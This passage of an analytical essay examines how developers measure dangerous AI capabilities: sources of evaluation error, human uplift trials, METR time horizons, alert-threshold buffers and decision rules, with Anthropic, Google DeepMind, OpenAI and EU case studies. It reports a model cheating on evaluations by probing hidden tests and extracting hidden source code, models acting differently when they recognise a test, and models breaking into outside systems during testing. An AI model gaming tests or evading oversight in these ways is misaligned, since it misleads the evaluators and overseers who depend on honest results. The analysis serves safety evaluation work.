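Leaked test questions, by contrast, can raise a model's score. Once questions and answers appear on the internet, they can end up in training data, and a model may remember answers it could not have worked out. If 10 of the 100 questions have leaked and the model gets all of them right, a model with a true rate of 56% will score about 60% on average. This can cause a false alarm, but leaks can also hide a danger. Companies often clear a new model by showing that it scores no higher than an older one they already consider safe. If the older model had seen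 some of the questions and the new one had not, the new model could be considerably more capable and still score the same.

A test that every strong model passes is "saturated" and can't locate a threshold beyond its hardest tasks. Scores of 97% and 98% on such a test give very little information about how far apart two models are. A saturated test can still rule out a dangerous capability, because a model that fails easy tasks almost certainly can't do hard ones, but passing it no longer shows that a model has the capability. METR's main set of software tasks became saturated in 2026, and in May METR added a warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

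A model that detects it is being tested may not behave as it would in ordinary use, so its score can overstate or understate its capability.

The hardest error to correct arises when the test tasks don't represent the real threat well. The AI Security Institute's cyber ranges have no security team watching the network, which makes them easier than a real attack. Virology questions test knowledge, but making a virus also takes steady hands and the ability to see why a cell culture has died. Ordinary office work shows a similar gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. METR has also found that models do much worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program checks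 whether it passes.

### Trials with human volunteers

The most direct way to close that gap is to measure uplift in people. The Frontier Model Forum describes two kinds of test that are closer to the threat than question sets. A bottleneck assessment checks whether a model supplies one skill that experts think stands between a novice and serious harm, such as laboratory technique. In a threat simulation, people carry out a large part of the scenario, some with the model and some without, and evaluators compare how many succeed in each group. The simulation doesn't depend on experts having identified the right bottleneck.

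Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (its published report on the model's abilities and safety tests) describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, plus or minus 13 points. Those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63%, plus or minus 13 points. Anthropic reported the uplift, the ratio of the two scores, as 2.53. If those ranges are 95% intervals, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.4, which would be modest help, to 4.4, which would be a large change in what an amateur can plan.

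*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a larger randomised trial, which tested 153 novices in the laboratory rather than on paper from June to August 2025. One group could use leading language models and the other had only the internet. Both attempted five tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic code. Four people (5.2%) in the group with models completed the core sequence, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group.

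The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. The biggest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but even this difference fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks after the trial, they estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with anything from a somewhat lower success rate to one more than two and a half times as high.

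Models may still help with laboratory work despite this result. On the full sequence, a rough 95% interval for the effect of having a model runs from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of 6. In the previous section's pathogen example, the threshold for a model without safeguards was an uplift of half a percentage point. A trial would need about 31,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 5.5%. No one will run that trial, so a developer with such a threshold has to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the model removes particular bottlenecks.

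The two trials also measured different things. Writing a plan is something language models do well, and the AI Security Institute's planning experiment found a large effect too. The weaker result in the laboratory suggests that planning trials overstate how much help a novice would get in practice. But the laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, and better ones were available by the time its results came out, so even if the results are sound, they may not apply to newer models.

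Researchers outside biology are trying faster designs. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. They were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Giving everyone the same task removes one large source of random error, but a result from one script may not hold for other research. Because the pilot compares a new model with an older one, it also can't show whether a model has reached a threshold whose baseline is a world without AI.

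### How long a task a model can do

METR's best-known measure expresses capability in human working time. For each task, it hires experts and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the model would succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person (the model itself is usually much faster). If h is that length and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the horizon for any success rate q is

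h × (1/q − 1)<sup>1/β</sup>.

With a 50% horizon of h = 12 hours and β = 1, the 80% horizon is 12 × ¼, or 3 hours. This model would exceed a 10-hour threshold for the 50% horizon but not for the 80% horizon. A threshold in hours therefore has to include the success rate.

The intervals for recent models are very wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that METR's task set has few very long tasks, and that METR has only guessed how long many of these would take a person. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's standard method gave 11.3 hours, and Tabbit lists the interval as 5 to 40 hours.

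*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. Sol's interval, from 5 to 40 hours, spans three doublings, or almost 11 months of progress. If a threshold were set at 20 hours, Sol might be months of progress past it or more than half a year short of it.

That interval doesn't account for the largest source of doubt about Sol, which is its cheating. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the model sometimes used early submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that contained information about the expected answer. METR normally counts these attempts as failures. Research & Development World reports that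 counting them as successes put the horizon above 270 hours, while discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

Which rule is right depends on what the measurement is for, so more data would not settle the question. A company that wants to know whether Sol can do honest software work should count cheating as failure. For a cyber threshold, the standard rule may give too low a figure, because extracting hidden code from a test environment is fairly close to the skill the threshold is meant to detect.

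Smaller choices also matter more as the tests become saturated. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the human times, which METR's analysis treats as exact. Allowing for random error in these times widened the intervals by only 14%. But if METR's experts were all unusually fast or slow, by about as much as individual experts differ from each other, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28–47%.

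The same analysis found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount leaves the growth rate unchanged. METR's data are therefore much better for estimating how fast models improve than for measuring how capable one model is, which is what applying a threshold requires. Even the estimated growth rate depends on which tasks are in the set. When METR (2026) enlarged its set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from about 165 days to 131.

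Equal multiples of time also don't correspond to equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A threshold at 10 minutes would have been a poor choice, because a very small improvement could move a model from well below it to well above it.

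METR has since added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's update, published on 20 November. Faisal, citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, which is near the top of the interval METR gave for Sol five months earlier.

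### One level for an uneven set of skills

Even a perfectly accurate overall score can hide differences between tasks that matter for a threshold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October the agents succeeded at 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The differences between kinds of work were much larger. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users.

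Suppose a developer tests only these two skills, weights them equally and sets its threshold at 60%. The agents average 52%, which is below the threshold, even though they score well above 60% at one skill. A system that scored 52% at both would get the same result, although it would be useful for different things.

Which system is more dangerous depends on how the harm comes about. If someone needs an AI system to do both jobs in sequence, and success at one doesn't affect the chance of success at the other, the uneven system succeeds 0.79 × 0.25, or about 20% of the time, and the even one succeeds 27% of the time. If the person can write the code and needs help only with monitoring, the uneven system succeeds 79% of the time and the even one 52%. Both systems average 52% across the two jobs, so the average doesn't show which is more dangerous in either case.

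This matters most for thresholds on automated AI research, which involves many kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's new tests of judgement. In one, models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The same models can finish very long programming tasks. They may be close to automating a research engineer's work but still poor at choosing which research to do, and a single number for "AI research" would hide that difference.

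Developers should therefore report a separate score for each skill in the smallest set that would make the harm possible. The model must have every skill in that set, so its weakest score matters most. OpenAI's figures also come from tasks that its researchers chose to give to agents. If the researchers start giving them harder tasks, the success rate could fall even as the agents improve.

### What reduces each error

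| Error | What reduces it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Too few tasks | More independent tasks | Each halving of the interval takes four times as many |
| Related tasks | More families, rather than more tasks in each | Unsuspected links between families |
| Weak elicitation | Better tools, more computing, removing refusals, a second team of testers | Methods that nobody has found yet |
| Leaked questions | New questions that testers keep private | Close copies already in the training data |
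| Saturated tests | Harder and longer tasks | Few human times to compare with |
| Poor stand-ins for the threat | Threat simulations and trials with people | The parts of an attack that nobody can safely test |
| Uneven skills | Separate scores for each skill | Skills missing from the threat model |

Developers have limited time before a release and can't pursue every remedy fully. METR's standard test takes at least one to two weeks, with six attempts at each task and about 1,000 runs in all. A rough calculation can help developers choose what to improve. Suppose weak elicitation lowers a model's score by 6 points and the random error on 100 tasks is 4.9 points. The typical total error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 7.7 points. Quadrupling the number of tasks reduces this to 6.5, while halving the elicitation error on the same 100 tasks reduces it to 5.7. Once a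 test has a hundred or so independent tasks, it is often better to spend the next week improving elicitation than adding tasks.

Testers don't know the size of the elicitation error. They can find a lower bound on it by having a second team test the same model on the same tasks. If the second team scores 7 points higher by using the model better, the first score was at least 7 points below what the model can do, allowing for random error. If the two scores match, the teams may have reached the model's limit, or both may have missed the same technique.

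More testing before release can't remove every systematic error. Users may later find methods or build tools that did not exist during the test. Testers can't try the most dangerous steps of a biological attack, so estimating harm from a score will always depend partly on expert opinion. Kasirzadeh adds that red-teaming depends on the testers' skill and creativity, which may not match those of real attackers, and recommends a larger buffer at higher safety levels while tests have such limits.

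## Setting a buffer below the threshold

A buffer is the gap between a capability threshold and the lower test result, called the alert threshold, at which a developer acts. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the developer assesses it more closely or starts preparing safeguards, even though the model probably hasn't reached the capability threshold yet. The tests can miss a dangerous model if the buffer is too narrow, but a buffer that is too wide makes the developer spend time and money on models that don't need the attention.

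### What the buffer has to cover

Random error can lower a model's score, and weak elicitation lowers it systematically. A model can improve after a test through more training, fine-tuning or better tools, and the developer may not find out until the next test. Safeguards also take time to build, and the model may keep improving in the meantime.

Take the earlier test of 100 independent tasks, with a threshold at a pass rate of 60%. The standard error there is about 4.9 points. Only scores that are too low can hide a dangerous model, so the developer needs a one-sided margin. About 95% of scores are no more than 1.645 standard errors below the true rate, which is 8 points. Suppose also that the testers usually miss 5 points of what a model can do, and that models gain 6 points in the three months between tests. The alert threshold is then

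60 − 8 − 5 − 6 = 41%.

For example, a model whose true score is 54% today will reach 60% by the next test. Weak elicitation lowers its expected score to 49%. The developer would miss it only if random error pushed the measured score below 41%, which would happen about 5% of the time.

The developer has to allow for weak elicitation and growth in full, because both leave the score below the level the model will reach. Adding the squares of the three allowances and taking the square root would give a narrower buffer of about 11 points, but that method is for independent errors that are equally likely to raise or lower a result.

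The buffer also causes false alarms. If a model's true score is 35% and the testers bring out everything it can do, it will still score 41% or more about one time in eight. Even after three more months of growth, it would still be 19 points short of the threshold.

An alert threshold of 41% leaves no time to build safeguards. A model just below it could score 60% by the next test and need safeguards immediately. The developer can build them in advance, stop work on the model until they are ready, or widen the buffer. If scores rise 2 points a month and safeguards take two months to build, the buffer must be 4 points wider, which lowers the alert threshold to 37%.

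### Larger tests and more frequent tests

| Test | Random error | Weak elicitation | Growth | Alert threshold | False alarms per test for a model at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, every three months | 8 | 5 | 6 | 41% | 12% |
| 400 tasks, every three months | 4 | 5 | 6 | 45% | Almost none |
| 100 tasks, every month | 8 | 5 | 2 | 45% | 2.5% |
| 400 tasks, every month | 4 | 5 | 2 | 49% | Almost none |
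| 100 tasks, every three months, plus two months to build safeguards | 8 | 5 | 10 | 37% | 37% |

Quadrupling the number of tasks and testing three times as often each narrow the buffer by 4 points. The larger test does more to prevent false alarms, because its scores vary less. With monthly testing, any of the three tests in a quarter could raise a false alarm. If the model stayed at 35% throughout, the chance that at least one of them would do so is about 7%, which is still lower than the chance with one quarterly test and the wider buffer.

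Good elicitation takes weeks, so a team that has to test every month may do it badly. If rushing raised the elicitation error from 5 points to 9, it would cancel the gain from testing monthly. A sensible compromise is to run a quick automated test often and a thorough one less often, or whenever the quick test shows a large change.

None of these buffers would cover a sudden jump like the one between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range. A developer that had allowed for 6 points of growth would have had no warning from that test. Scoring each step of the attack separately would help, since a model may improve at several steps before it can complete the attack. A cautious developer would also base its buffer on the largest gain it has seen between two tests, rather than the average gain.

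The drawbacks of a wide buffer depend mostly on what the alert requires. At 2 points a month, a model would go from 41% to 60% in nine and a half months. If the alert requires full safeguards, users may lose some of the model's benefits for most of a year before the safeguards are needed. If it requires only a closer assessment, a false alarm takes up a few weeks of experts' time. A developer can therefore use a wide buffer for closer assessment and a narrower one for the most burdensome safeguards.

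### Guard bands in industry

Manufacturers have a similar problem when they inspect parts with imperfect instruments. JCGM (2012), an international guide to conformity assessment, describes the usual solution, which is to accept a part only if its measured value is inside the permitted range by some margin, called a guard band. A common width is twice the standard uncertainty of the measurement. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this keeps the chance that an accepted part is outside the limit to at most 2.3%. On the 100-task test, the same rule would allow 9.8 points for random error instead of 8.

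The guide illustrates the trade-off with a factory that makes resistors, which must be within 0.2 ohms of 1,500. Its inspectors accept only those that measure within 0.18 ohms. Out of 100 resistors, 10 are faulty. The inspectors reject 9 of these, along with 7 good ones, and accept 84, of which one is faulty. Nearly half of the rejected resistors are good, but inspection cuts the share of faulty ones among those sold from 10% to about 1%. A wider guard band would let through fewer faulty resistors and reject more good ones.

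A guard band can also be set above the threshold, which favours the party being tested. If a police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%, officers who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a 100 km/h limit should issue a ticket only at a measured speed of about 107 km/h or more. A developer that waits for clear proof that a model has crossed a threshold is using the same rule. On the 100-task test, it would act at a score of 68% instead of 41%. The rule makes sense for speeding because a wrongful fine is worse than a missed one, but few people would want to give the same benefit of the doubt to a model that might help someone build weapons.

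The comparison with industry is limited because AI developers lack information that the factory has. The factory knows how large its ordinary meter's errors are because it can check the meter against a much more accurate one. Nobody has a more accurate instrument for measuring what an attacker could do with a model. The factory also knows how its resistors vary, so JCGM can calculate that 7 of the 16 rejected ones were good. An AI developer tests only a few models a year, each different from the last, so it can't calculate what share of its alarms will be false.

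A resistor also stays roughly the same after inspection, whereas someone can give a model new tools the next day. A factory can reduce its mistakes by making parts that are rarely close to the limit. AI developers can't do this for long, because a series of steadily improving models has to pass through the region just below the threshold. Guard bands are therefore a good way to handle the 8 points for random error, but they provide no method for estimating the other 11.

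### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

The first version of Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023, defined its buffer in effective compute, which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing. A method that gets the same result from half the operations doubles a model's effective compute. Anthropic aimed to design its tests to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. It also promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

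Suppose a model would become dangerous at 60 units of effective compute. The tests should trigger at 10 units. If a model narrowly avoids triggering them, its next test comes at about 40 units, and training can continue up to 60 while staff run that test. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's later example, going from 40 units to 60 takes about two months, or about one month if progress were twice as fast.

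Under the 2023 policy, if an alarm came before the safeguards for the next level were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If it found that the test had been too cautious and the model was not close to dangerous, it would write new tests and amend the policy, with the board's approval, before resuming. If the model was close, training would stay paused until the safeguards were ready. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down the weights and its leaders would consider deleting them.

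Testers could not easily tell how much effective compute was a sixth of the dangerous level. They had to predict how a model at the dangerous level would score, although nobody had built one. They could extrapolate from tests of smaller models, but some skills appear abruptly. The threshold also described what a model could help people do, which no test measured directly.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not predict with confidence how far a model was from the threshold, so it had relied on observations and rough predictions. The company thought this approach posed minimal risk while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later. It also found that some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting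 the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. A buffer should allow for such errors, which requires an estimate of their size.

Anthropic dropped the figure in the policy it adopted that month, explaining that the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to support a precise buffer. It replaced the figure with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. Testers had to match the effort they expected from attackers and estimate informally how further training and research would change the results. These requirements account for weak elicitation and later capability gains, but they don't set a total distance that outsiders could check.

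Anthropic's new policy also extended the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six. The company had finished one round three days late, and it reported that the extra days had allowed better elicitation. In the 100-task example, the longer interval would do more harm than good, because it would add 6 points of growth and remove at most 5 points of elicitation error. Anthropic's situation was better because it still tested after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and the six-month interval applied only to improvements made after a model's main training.

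One of the 2024 changes worked much like an alert threshold. Until then, a model that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive on its own would have triggered stronger safeguards. Anthropic decided that these abilities, at the levels it had first considered, did not require stronger safeguards, and turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that would prompt more tests and faster preparation.

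### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind defines an alert threshold for each of its critical levels to flag when a model might reach that level before the next assessment. The alert can draw on expert judgement as well as test scores. To reduce elicitation error, testers try to give the model the tools and computing power that other people are likely to use with it. For automated AI research, the company can also look at how much its own work has sped up, since it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into that research than it does.

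Google DeepMind runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the improvement could undermine the reasons for judging the risk acceptable. Staff use lighter automated tests to help decide whether a version meets these conditions. If progress is so fast that the buffer may no longer be adequate, the company may test more often or adjust the alert thresholds.

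When a model reaches an alert threshold, experts assess how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response. If they judge that the model is still distant and the risk acceptable, the response may include moving the alert threshold. This is reasonable when the original threshold was a poor guess, because otherwise every new model would set off the same false alarm. But a company could also move the threshold to avoid an inconvenient alarm.

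Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an ambiguous case of this kind. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert threshold for biological and other mass-casualty weapons. Google could not at first rule out that the model had reached the critical level, but later concluded that it had not. It then updated its framework. Under the new version, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, although it did notably better than Deep Think on a benchmark of gene-cloning problems and showed no significant change on one about virology. The different result therefore seems to come from the new method, which Google considers better calibrated to real-world harm, rather than a weaker model. Google kept its safeguards in place as a precaution, so the change had less effect than it might have.

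Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro all reached the alert threshold for cyber attacks, and Google concluded each time that the model was below the critical level. The first alert was useful because it prompted a closer look, but once every new model reaches the alert threshold, reaching it gives no further warning. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the older set of tests and none of the 13 in the newer set from start to finish. The newer set would be a better basis for the next alert because it can still measure improvement.

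### The safety margin in the EU Code

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice requires signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. It sets no number. The margin must be "appropriate" for the risk and take three kinds of uncertainty into account:

- changes in the source of the risk, such as improvements to the model after its assessment;
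- limits of the assessment, such as weak elicitation and how accurate similar assessments have been in the past;
- safeguards that may fail, for example because people get round them or switch them off.

The last of these goes beyond the buffer in the 100-task example, which concerns only what the model can do. A developer could measure a model's capabilities perfectly and still need a margin because its filters might stop only 80% of attackers, not the 90% it expects.

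The Code also has requirements about timing. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far, which shows how long they have to prepare safeguards. They must run lighter tests at trigger points that they choose and justify, defined for example by time, training compute or the number of people with access. They must also act when they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable. For their most capable models, they generally have to update their report to the EU's AI Office at least every six months.

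That report has to detail the safety margin and describe the conditions under which the argument for proceeding would no longer hold. This is probably the most useful requirement, because the word "appropriate" alone rules out very little. One developer could choose a buffer of 5 points and another 20, and both could claim to comply. If they have to explain their figures, the AI Office can at least ask the first developer how 5 points could cover growth, elicitation and random error together.

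### A number or a reasoned case

A numerical buffer mainly prevents a developer from lowering its standards after it has seen the results. Suppose three successive models score 20, 14 and 9 points below a threshold. A developer that only has to show that each model is "sufficiently far" below the threshold could release all three, because each decision resembles the last. With a fixed buffer of 19 points, it would have to stop and investigate after testing the second model. If it published the scores, outsiders could also check that it had done so.

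A developer that controls the test can easily get round the alert threshold. Suppose a model scores 48%, and the developer replaces 20 typical tasks out of 100 with tasks that the model can't do. Its expected score falls to about 38%, below the alert threshold of 41%, although the model hasn't changed. The developer could also raise the alert threshold to 45% by assuming that scores will grow by 2 points between tests instead of 6. A buffer can also fail without any manipulation, if a developer adopts a number before anyone can measure it. Anthropic's sixfold buffer gave little protection in a domain where the tests weren't designed to establish it.

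A reasoned case can use evidence that doesn't fit into a score, such as an expert's observation that a model keeps failing at one essential step. It can also cover dangers that the planned tests missed. Anthropic gave this as one reason for the change. It also said that fixed tests might be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. But the people making the case usually want to release the model. They can emphasise the tests it failed, explain away the ones it passed, and never state how close would be too close. The case also gets harder to make honestly as models approach the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research required judgements more subjective than it would like.

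A better use of the number is to decide when the developer must make a reasoned case. Before testing, the developer would publish the alert threshold and the separate allowances for random error, elicitation, growth and the time to build safeguards. If the model scored below the threshold, a short report would be enough. If it scored above, the developer would have to add the safeguards or publish a detailed argument that the model doesn't need them yet. This would work even if the number were only roughly right, since a mistake would usually lead to an unnecessary report or a somewhat late one.

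A developer that changes its tests or moves an alert threshold should score the same model under the old and new versions and publish both results. Doing this for Gemini 3 Pro would have shown whether the model triggered the earlier biological alert. Developers should also compare their allowances with the progress that followed, as the Code's reference to past accuracy implies. If a developer allowed 6 points for growth and its next model gained 12, it should lower the alert threshold by another 6 points and keep it there until it has a good reason to expect slower progress.

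## Deciding when tests cannot settle which side a model is on

Even with a sensible buffer, a developer will sometimes finish its tests without knowing whether a model has crossed a threshold. It then needs a rule for deciding whether to add the required safeguards. Under a proof rule, it adds them only after showing that the model has crossed the threshold. Under a ruling-out rule, it adds them unless it can show that the model is still below the threshold.

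In the earlier example of a 100-task test with a threshold at 60%, the proof rule would require the developer to act starting at a score of 68%, and the ruling-out rule starting at 41%. Between those scores, only the ruling-out rule would require action. If scores rise by 2 points a month, a developer's newest models will spend more than a year in that range, so the developer should expect to be in doubt often.

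### What each rule costs

The proof rule can miss a danger, while the ruling-out rule can restrict a harmless model. Suppose 100 models fall in the doubtful range and 30 of them have crossed the threshold. The proof rule leaves those 30 without safeguards. The ruling-out rule applies safeguards to them but needlessly restricts the other 70. If a needless restriction does 1 unit of harm and a missed danger does M units, the total harm is 30M under the proof rule and 70 under the ruling-out rule. The ruling-out rule therefore does less harm when a missed danger is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a needless restriction.

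For a single model, let p be the probability that it has crossed and R the cost of restricting it needlessly. Acting is worthwhile when pM is greater than (1 − p)R, which means when

p > R/(R + M).

This assumes that the safeguards work, and it ignores the burden they impose when the model really is dangerous. A developer that wants to be 95% sure a model is dangerous before restricting it treats a needless restriction as 19 times as bad as a missed danger. One that acts at anything above 5% treats the missed danger as 19 times as bad. When the danger is thousands of deaths, the 5% threshold is much easier to defend.

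The right probability also depends on the safeguard. Here are three measures against a danger with M = 100, again with invented costs.

| Measure | Cost if needless | Take it if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on questions and answers | 1 | 1% |
| Release to selected users only | 10 | 9% |
| Halting development | 50 | 33% |

A developer that puts the probability at 20% should therefore install the filters and limit the release, but continue development. It can use different rules for different decisions.

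A needless restriction mostly hurts the company and its customers, while a missed danger mostly hurts strangers. If the company expects to bear only 1% of the harm from a missed danger, its own M is 1 instead of 100, and it would wait for a probability of 50% before installing even the filters. This is a good reason to set the rule before anyone sees the test results.

The rules also give companies different incentives to test. Under the proof rule, a company with poor tests can carry on because it hasn't shown that the model is dangerous. Under the ruling-out rule, a company with poor tests has to keep safeguards it may not need, so it gains from paying for better tests. But the safeguards could stay in place indefinitely if nobody can design a test that rules out the danger.

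### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

In 2025, Anthropic's policy required stricter protections, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), for any model that had reached the threshold for helping novices with weapons of mass destruction. It required the same protections for any model that Anthropic had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below that threshold.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) traces the decision on Claude Opus 4 back to the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold not to need ASL-3 protections, but it had improved on tasks that stand in for parts of weapons work, and Anthropic expected later models to come close to the threshold soon. The company decided to apply the protections to its next most advanced model whether or not it had established that the model needed them. It wanted them ready in time, and it expected the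 first version to have faults that would only be found by using it.

Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the stand-in tasks. Some outside experts who tried to get dangerous help from it reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers ten kinds of test for weapons risks, from knowledge questions to trials with volunteers, but together they could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic tested at the same time, improved more modestly and did not approach the threshold, so the tests could still rule out that it needed ASL-3.

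Anthropic released Opus 4 with the ASL-3 protections and ruled out a need for the next level up. In *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, it reserved the right to remove or adjust these protections if it later found that the model was below the threshold. The direct drawbacks were fairly small. The new filters needed a moderate amount of extra computing and initially covered only biological weapons. They sometimes blocked legitimate questions, so Anthropic gave exemptions to organisations it had vetted.

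Nine months later, Anthropic still had no firm answer about biology. It was still improving its ASL-3 protections, and an extensive laboratory trial it had supported had produced ambiguous results. Precaution had given the company time to investigate, but the evidence did not arrive soon enough to affect the decision on Opus 4.

A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asks how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic only treats as ASL-3. The protections are the same, so there is no difference for users. But a formal finding can bring other duties, such as Anthropic's earlier commitment to define the next level's tests in advance, and the commenter wonders whether the provisional wording meant that Anthropic had not technically broken that commitment. A developer can avoid this suspicion by stating that a provisional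 decision carries the same duties as a formal one.

### OpenAI's High designations

OpenAI took a similar approach to High, the lower of its two thresholds. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company described in June 2025 how it was strengthening safeguards, expanding tests and working with outside experts as its models approached High in biology. It treated models as High in biology that year and began treating them as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

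Particle's *OpenAI Flags Rising Cyber Risk in Next Models* reports OpenAI's results on capture-the-flag contests, in which a player breaks into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Solving a contest puzzle is much easier than breaking into a defended company network, so these scores could not prove that a model was High. But a gain of 49 points in three months is about eight times the growth the buffer example allowed for. If a company had waited for proof while scores rose that fast, it might have had no time left to build safeguards.

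Later events also suggest that acting early had little downside. OpenAI has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February, and it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model before Astra, at the High level. If the February decision was a false alarm, OpenAI applied safeguards a few months early. When models improve steadily, a needless restriction does limited harm because a later model will probably need the safeguards anyway. This reasoning does not hold for a capability that stalls just below its threshold.

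### Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research

Anthropic found it even harder to decide whether a model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to write an affirmative case that identifies the main risks of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own and explains how the company has reduced them.

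On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. Ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and subjective, so the company also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage Anthropic's work or other people's. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable.

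That promise is easier to apply than the threshold, because testers can compare two models by giving them the same tasks. The threshold requires them to decide whether a model could replace a junior researcher, so they have to agree on what the researcher does, including the parts that nobody writes down. The promise also reduced the temptation to stretch the evidence, because Anthropic had to write a report whichever way it decided.

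A report is a weak precaution, though, because it explains the risks and the protections already in place but need not add new protections. If Opus 4.6 had in fact crossed the threshold, the report would have given the public a useful analysis but would not have changed the model they received.

Sabotage is also hard to test for because a model may recognise the test and behave well only during it. By one of Anthropic's measures, Opus 4.6 talked less about being tested than Opus 4.5 did, which would normally be a good sign for the tests. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2* quotes Anthropic's warning that further analysis had confounded this result. Its author expects such talk to peak when models are capable enough to notice a test but not to stop mentioning it. A later fall could mean that the tests had become less trustworthy.

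### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI's decisions on Astra are the fullest public example of a company deciding how to classify a model when tests cannot show which side of a threshold it is on, and the only example so far at the company's highest threshold.

| Date in 2026 | Evidence or decision | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| July | Other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during tests | Paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's |
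| 7 August | Could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cyber | Paused all Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Evidence still preliminary | Kept many workloads paused and its largest training run on hold |
| 28 August | New requirements in place for large runs | Restarted a large run it had paused |
| 1 September | Found that Astra was Critical | Announced a release "soon", with limits on cyber access |
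| 3 September | Judged the safeguards sufficient | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

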